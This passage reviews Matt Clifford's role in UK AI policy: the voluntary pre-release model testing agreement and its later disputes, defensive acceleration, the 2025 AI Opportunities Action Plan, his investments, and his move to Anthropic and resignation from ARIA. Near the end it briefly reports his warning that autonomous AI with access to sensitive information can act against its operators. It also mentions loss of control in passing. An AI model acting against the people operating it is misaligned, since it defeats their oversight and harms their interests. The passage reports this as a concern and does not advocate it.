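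Clifford replied that, outside the most powerful general-purpose models, AI changes the scale of a problem more than its kind. If it was already unlawful to mislead voters with a doctored photograph of Clark, he said, it would be unlawful with AI too, and the regulator would need more staff and skills instead of new powers. Clark called this a fair point but said it was worth checking the regulators' powers "rather than assuming" they were sufficient. Clark had the stronger argument, because Clifford admitted that he knew nothing about the Electoral Commission and had said earlier in the session that AI might amplify existing risks, including misinformation, "into a difference of kind as well as magnitude".

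Other critics thought that attention to distant catastrophes was crowding out harms that were already happening. Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, which he had used himself in June. He said that twelve months was a long time in AI, so the dangers of the 2024 models were short-term too. This answers the point about timing, but not the concern that these dangers were taking ministers' attention away from existing harms. His better evidence was the demonstration about social class, which contradicted reports that the organisers had left out the subject of bias. But he accepted that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

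Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked about the testing agreement. Clifford said it was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

### What became of the testing agreement

The companies had promised less in public than Clifford's account implied. He told MPs that nine developers had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release, and that the published statement showed them agreeing to provide access. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement in question, contains no such promise. In it, the companies and governments recognised the importance of collaborating on testing and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The companies may have gone further in private, since the government was negotiating separate access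 agreements with three of them.

The statement also gives each government a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most leading models came from the United States, so this wording gave Britain a weak claim to test them first.

In February 2024, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI Safety Institute, still insisted that companies had agreed to government tests before release, China Daily reported. That spring, the AI Safety Newsletter, citing reporting by Politico, said that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before releasing a model. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without doing so, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

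Cooperation then improved, and by November 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model, according to *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024). In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, but gave it to the British institute, the only government body outside the United States to receive it. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This was close to what Clifford had described to the MPs, with a government testing a dangerous model before the public could use it.

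In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies", according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration dropped the request in October. The institute regained access after 17 days.

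Clifford had warned Butler that the companies could walk away, but in this case the pressure came from another government. The AI Security Institute still cannot compel anyone to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that changing this would take legislation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

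## From defensive technology to the AI action plan and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

After the Bletchley Park summit, Clifford returned to Entrepreneurs First and looked for a way to address AI risk from the private sector. In May 2024, he announced in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) that he would help people start companies that defend against dangerous technology. Supporters call this approach defensive acceleration, or def/acc.

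### Blunting the spear or strengthening the shield

Clifford believed that scientific and technological progress is the source of almost everything people value. When progress creates dangerous capabilities, as it sometimes does, a society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating the technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. He conceded that technology alone would not save anyone, but he thought better defence was "close to a free lunch" because it is worth having whatever one believes about regulation.

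He presented the AI risks as questions for founders. Two were about dangers he had named on TalkTV: cyberattacks by terrorists with far more powerful tools, and engineered pandemics. He widened the second to include natural pandemics. He also asked how to preserve a shared sense of reality in a hostile information environment, how to preserve human agency, and how to make a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well. The questions about agency and agents come closest to loss of control, though people could also lose agency by handing their decisions to systems that work as intended.

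Clifford ran the programme himself in London from September 2024. Founders received a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. Entrepreneurs First could then invest $125,000 in a company for an 8 per cent share, plus another $125,000 that would convert into shares later.

The testing he had promoted in 2023 doesn't fit neatly under either spear or shield. A government that tests a model learns how dangerous it is, but someone must then decide whether to hold the model back or prepare for its release. The essay doesn't address the hardest case, in which testers find a danger that nobody yet knows how to defend against.

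"Close to a free lunch" is also too generous. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange shares Clifford's enthusiasm for the idea but explains that it is difficult in biology because attackers have most of the advantages. A pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and one vial of pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose from more than 1,500 known pathogens and keep trying, while defenders must be ready for all of them and succeed every time. Defenders' main advantages are that they have more money and can mostly work in the open.

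A tool that helps both sides equally can therefore leave the defenders no safer. Moulange's example is protein design, which can improve a vaccine or a pathogen. He is more hopeful about tools that identify an engineered organism and trace it to a laboratory, since they deter attackers without helping them. Even then, someone has to check that the defenders need the tool and can use it. Clifford's decision to work through start-ups partly provides this check, because customers stop paying for things that don't work. Working through start-ups helps less where the market fails. Moulange cites GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine using the same technology.

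Clifford's own example has a similar problem. He joked that Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages with better missile defence. But a country that expects its rival to shoot down its missiles may build more of them. His claim is strongest for defences that attackers cannot copy or overwhelm, and a founder has to identify those defences before starting the company.

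### What the action plan says about safety

Clifford's next government job was explicitly about AI's opportunities. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, asked him for a plan to make Britain richer through AI. Clifford led the review from 22 July to 3 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out on 13 January and made 50 recommendations. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, accepted them all and made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities.

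Most of the plan concerns data centres, public data, skills and government purchasing. Eight recommendations come under a heading about regulation, safety and assurance, and one of those is about copyright. Clifford called Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation a strength to preserve. He wanted the government to protect citizens from the most significant risks without blocking what AI could do for the country.

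He asked ministers to keep funding and expanding the AI Safety Institute, including its research on testing models and on making society more resilient. He also wrote that it was "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. He said a top priority of any regulation should be to preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built. That condition limits how tough the rules could be, because the institute relied on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tested.

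His proposals for other regulators were mainly about speed. He said regulators should get money for AI expertise, set up "sandboxes" where firms can try products under supervision, and report each year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation and growth, including how long their licensing decisions took. He did not ask them to report the harms they had prevented. If regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, he suggested considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products, override sector rules and accept liability for the risks. He proposed starting with small pilots.

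This is consistent with his position at Bletchley, where he wanted heavy scrutiny of the most powerful models and little for everyone else. He also repeated his argument that safety helps adoption, this time pointing to the growth of Britain's cyber security industry. But the plan contains nothing about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Clifford wrote that the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" seemed much greater than the risks of the opposite. He was comparing a country that spends too little on AI with one that spends too much, and arguing that existing models would repay the investment even if progress slowed. He was not weighing lost growth against a catastrophe, so the remark is not evidence of his view of those dangers.

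*UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan* (The Digital Insider) quotes Pia Hüsch of RUSI, a defence think tank, as saying that the plan put growth first and shifted attention from safety and regulation, the previous government's priorities. A month later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025) reported the change alongside a government agreement with Anthropic on public services. Clifford was the prime minister's adviser at the time, but that alone doesn't show he was behind either decision.

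### Jobs and "muscular adoption"

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In June, Clifford told London Tech Week that talk of AI obliterating the job market was not a "helpful framing", according to Tech.eu's *AI job apocalypse not “helpful framing”, says UK prime minister’s AI adviser*. This criticism concerned the effect of such predictions and did not address whether Amodei was right. Clifford preferred to ask how AI could make workers more effective, and warned that Britain would lose out to other countries if it was slow to adopt the technology.

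Clifford left his Downing Street post at the end of July to spend more time with his family, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025). That autumn, in Bradford, where he grew up, he made a broader case for what he called "muscular adoption", Highfield reports in *How Britain can harness the AI revolution*. The idea draws on Jeffrey Ding's research on how technologies spread through economies. Clifford argued that a country that uses a general-purpose technology ambitiously can shape its development more than a country that only does the frontier research. No model could run a hospital yet, he said, but British hospitals that worked closely with developers could help make a system that suited their needs instead of importing one from California.

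This is a change of emphasis from the action plan, in which he wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and to have national champions at the frontier. The new emphasis is more realistic for a medium-sized country, but the influence it promises depends on what the customer can do if the supplier refuses. A hospital that has rebuilt its work around one American model is in a poor position to bargain. Clifford acknowledged this problem in *Going for Growth*, a BBC interview with Amol Rajan published on 30 April 2026, where he said he had negotiated with two American administrations and found Britain's lack of bargaining chips a real problem. He therefore wanted "AI sovereignty", by which he meant having enough important AI companies at home to gain a say in international rules and a share of the profits. He thought self-sufficiency was impossible.

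When a new technology puts people out of work, a government can support them by taxing the wealth the technology creates. Clifford worried that with AI this wealth might grow mostly abroad while Britain lost jobs and tax revenue. Slow adoption would make this worse, because finance, law and the other industries Britain relies on could lose business to faster-moving competitors just as more people needed help.

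He was fairly optimistic about the jobs themselves. He expected some firms to fail or change their workforces a great deal, and said the country wasn't ready for the disruption. But he added, "I don't buy the narrative that there'll be no jobs", and thought there would almost certainly still be entry-level office work. That is compatible with Amodei's forecast, which would still leave half of those jobs.

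Clifford argued mainly from history that technologies that raised productivity had been good for people, who had usually found new work. He therefore thought those predicting a jobs apocalypse should have to prove their case. He also pointed out that chess is far more popular now than in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but admitted that the comparison had many faults. The largest is probably that people watch chess because they enjoy seeing other people play, while few customers care whether a person processes their invoice.

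On inequality, he said, "I do worry about concentration of power and wealth with AI". He rejected the idea that Britain was already rich enough and only needed to share its money differently. He wanted economic growth and wider ownership of companies, and noted that British pension funds had reduced the proportion of their assets held in shares from about three-quarters in the late 1990s to about a quarter. He acknowledged his own interest in the subject, as he had raised close to a billion dollars for venture funds, none of it from UK pension funds.

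Rajan also raised the concern of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that companies were racing when they should slow down and collaborate. Clifford's reply was almost entirely about who has power. He said that trying to stop Hassabis, Amodei or their rivals was not the right approach, and that Britain needed a seat at the table. He had gone into government, he said, partly because he did not want a few private American companies to determine the future of AI by themselves.

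### His investments

Clifford's critics had been asking since January 2025 whether his business interests influenced his advice. *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment*, an article in the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported that his public register left out his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, which ran a £40 million fund. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and advised on no AI company. The department said he had declared all his relevant interests to it, though it had not published them all. He stepped down from the board that month, as the newsletter began asking questions.

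In March, Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that he had interests in nearly 500 technology firms, 449 of them through Entrepreneurs First. An unnamed industry source objected that the government had asked one man with so many AI investments to write the policy, then accepted every recommendation on the day the plan came out. The newsletter also found that at least eight companies in his firm's portfolio were involved in the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that supported exempting AI developers from copyright law. Clifford had recommended looser rules on the use of copyrighted text and data in his plan.

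Clifford agreed that it was crucial to manage "any actual or perceived conflict of interest" and said the department's safeguards did so. According to the UK government's register, as adviser he could make no new AI investments, had to stay out of his firm's decisions about AI companies and public procurement, and agreed to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty without profiting from any rise in its value after he signed. But these conditions applied to the post he took up in January 2025, after he had written the plan, and the register lists none for the review itself.

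Some of his recommendations, such as faster government purchasing and payment for start-ups that get through its early rounds, would plausibly help companies like those he owned shares in. An adviser with no shares might well have recommended the same things. His investments also don't explain a move from emphasising danger to emphasising growth particularly well, because he had a stake in both. A firm that owns 8 per cent of a company selling defences against AI-assisted attacks benefits when people take those attacks seriously.

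### Anthropic and the resignation from ARIA

According to McDonald (2026), the science minister, officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed conditions under which he could remain chair of ARIA. On 2 September it became public that Anthropic had appointed him managing director of international affairs, a role in which he would lead its work with governments outside North America. In a post quoted by the technology news site The Stack, he wrote that no single party should decide how AI affects the world, and that people everywhere should have a real say in how their societies use it.

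Objections came immediately. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest". She repeated this to the AI minister on 4 September in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and Onwurah asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted.

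Anthropic had already responded on 2 September. It said that Clifford would take no part in ARIA business involving the company, that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to this arrangement, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, made the spending decisions (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

The arrangement lasted less than a week. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Ministers asked him to stay until 6 November while they looked for a successor. McDonald wrote that during those two months ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards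 were working. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs another Commons committee, asked whether officials had considered how the original arrangement would look to the public.

The Next Web reported that nobody had accused Clifford of impropriety and that there was no evidence of any. His critics are concerned about influence. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy warned that a former adviser who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for a fair transition to AI, went further in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He wrote that British start-ups would now compete with a lobbyist who made his contacts in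 a job where he was supposed to champion those start-ups, and that people who join the big AI companies give up their claim to be "independent actors".

Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. His answer is about how he left ARIA, not about his independence, where Darling's concern is reasonable. Clifford's statements about AI policy are now best read as those of a company's representative, particularly when he urges governments to adopt AI, since Anthropic sells it. But he was urging adoption well before he took the job, and he gave his warnings three years earlier. He appears to have made no public statement about catastrophic risk since joining Anthropic. His website describes his work there as helping governments "manage the transition to powerful AI".

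### A change of view or a change of brief

The action plan is weak evidence of what Clifford feared about AI, because Starmer's government commissioned it, in its words, "to enhance growth and productivity". Sunak had wanted his help with safety. The contrast between the TalkTV interview and the plan may therefore reflect what each prime minister asked him to do, rather than a change from worrying about AI to promoting it.

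Much of the record supports the second explanation. Clifford had talked on TalkTV about cures for disease and a more productive economy, and in the def/acc essay he wanted to speed up progress "while taking risk seriously". He sat on the AI Safety Institute's advisory board throughout his work on the plan. Months after leaving government, he still warned in Bradford that advanced AI with autonomy and access to sensitive information can act against the interests of the people operating it.

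But the difference in briefs cannot explain what he chose to talk about once he no longer had one. His best-known speech after leaving Downing Street, in October 2025, was about making Britain rich again. In Bradford he again compared AI to Covid, but he used the comparison to introduce a complaint that British firms were slow to adopt technology, where on TalkTV he had used it to warn of danger. He still believed that AI was advancing faster than people realised, but he was drawing a different lesson from it.

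His emphasis therefore shifted, even if his beliefs about the dangers stayed much the same. The clearest sign is how he judged his own plan. In April 2026 he told the BBC that the government had done well on the things it controlled directly, and he blamed planning and electricity prices for slow progress on data centres. He had earlier told ministers it was essential to clarify the rules for frontier models quickly, but he did not mention those rules to the BBC, although testing by the AI Security Institute was still voluntary.
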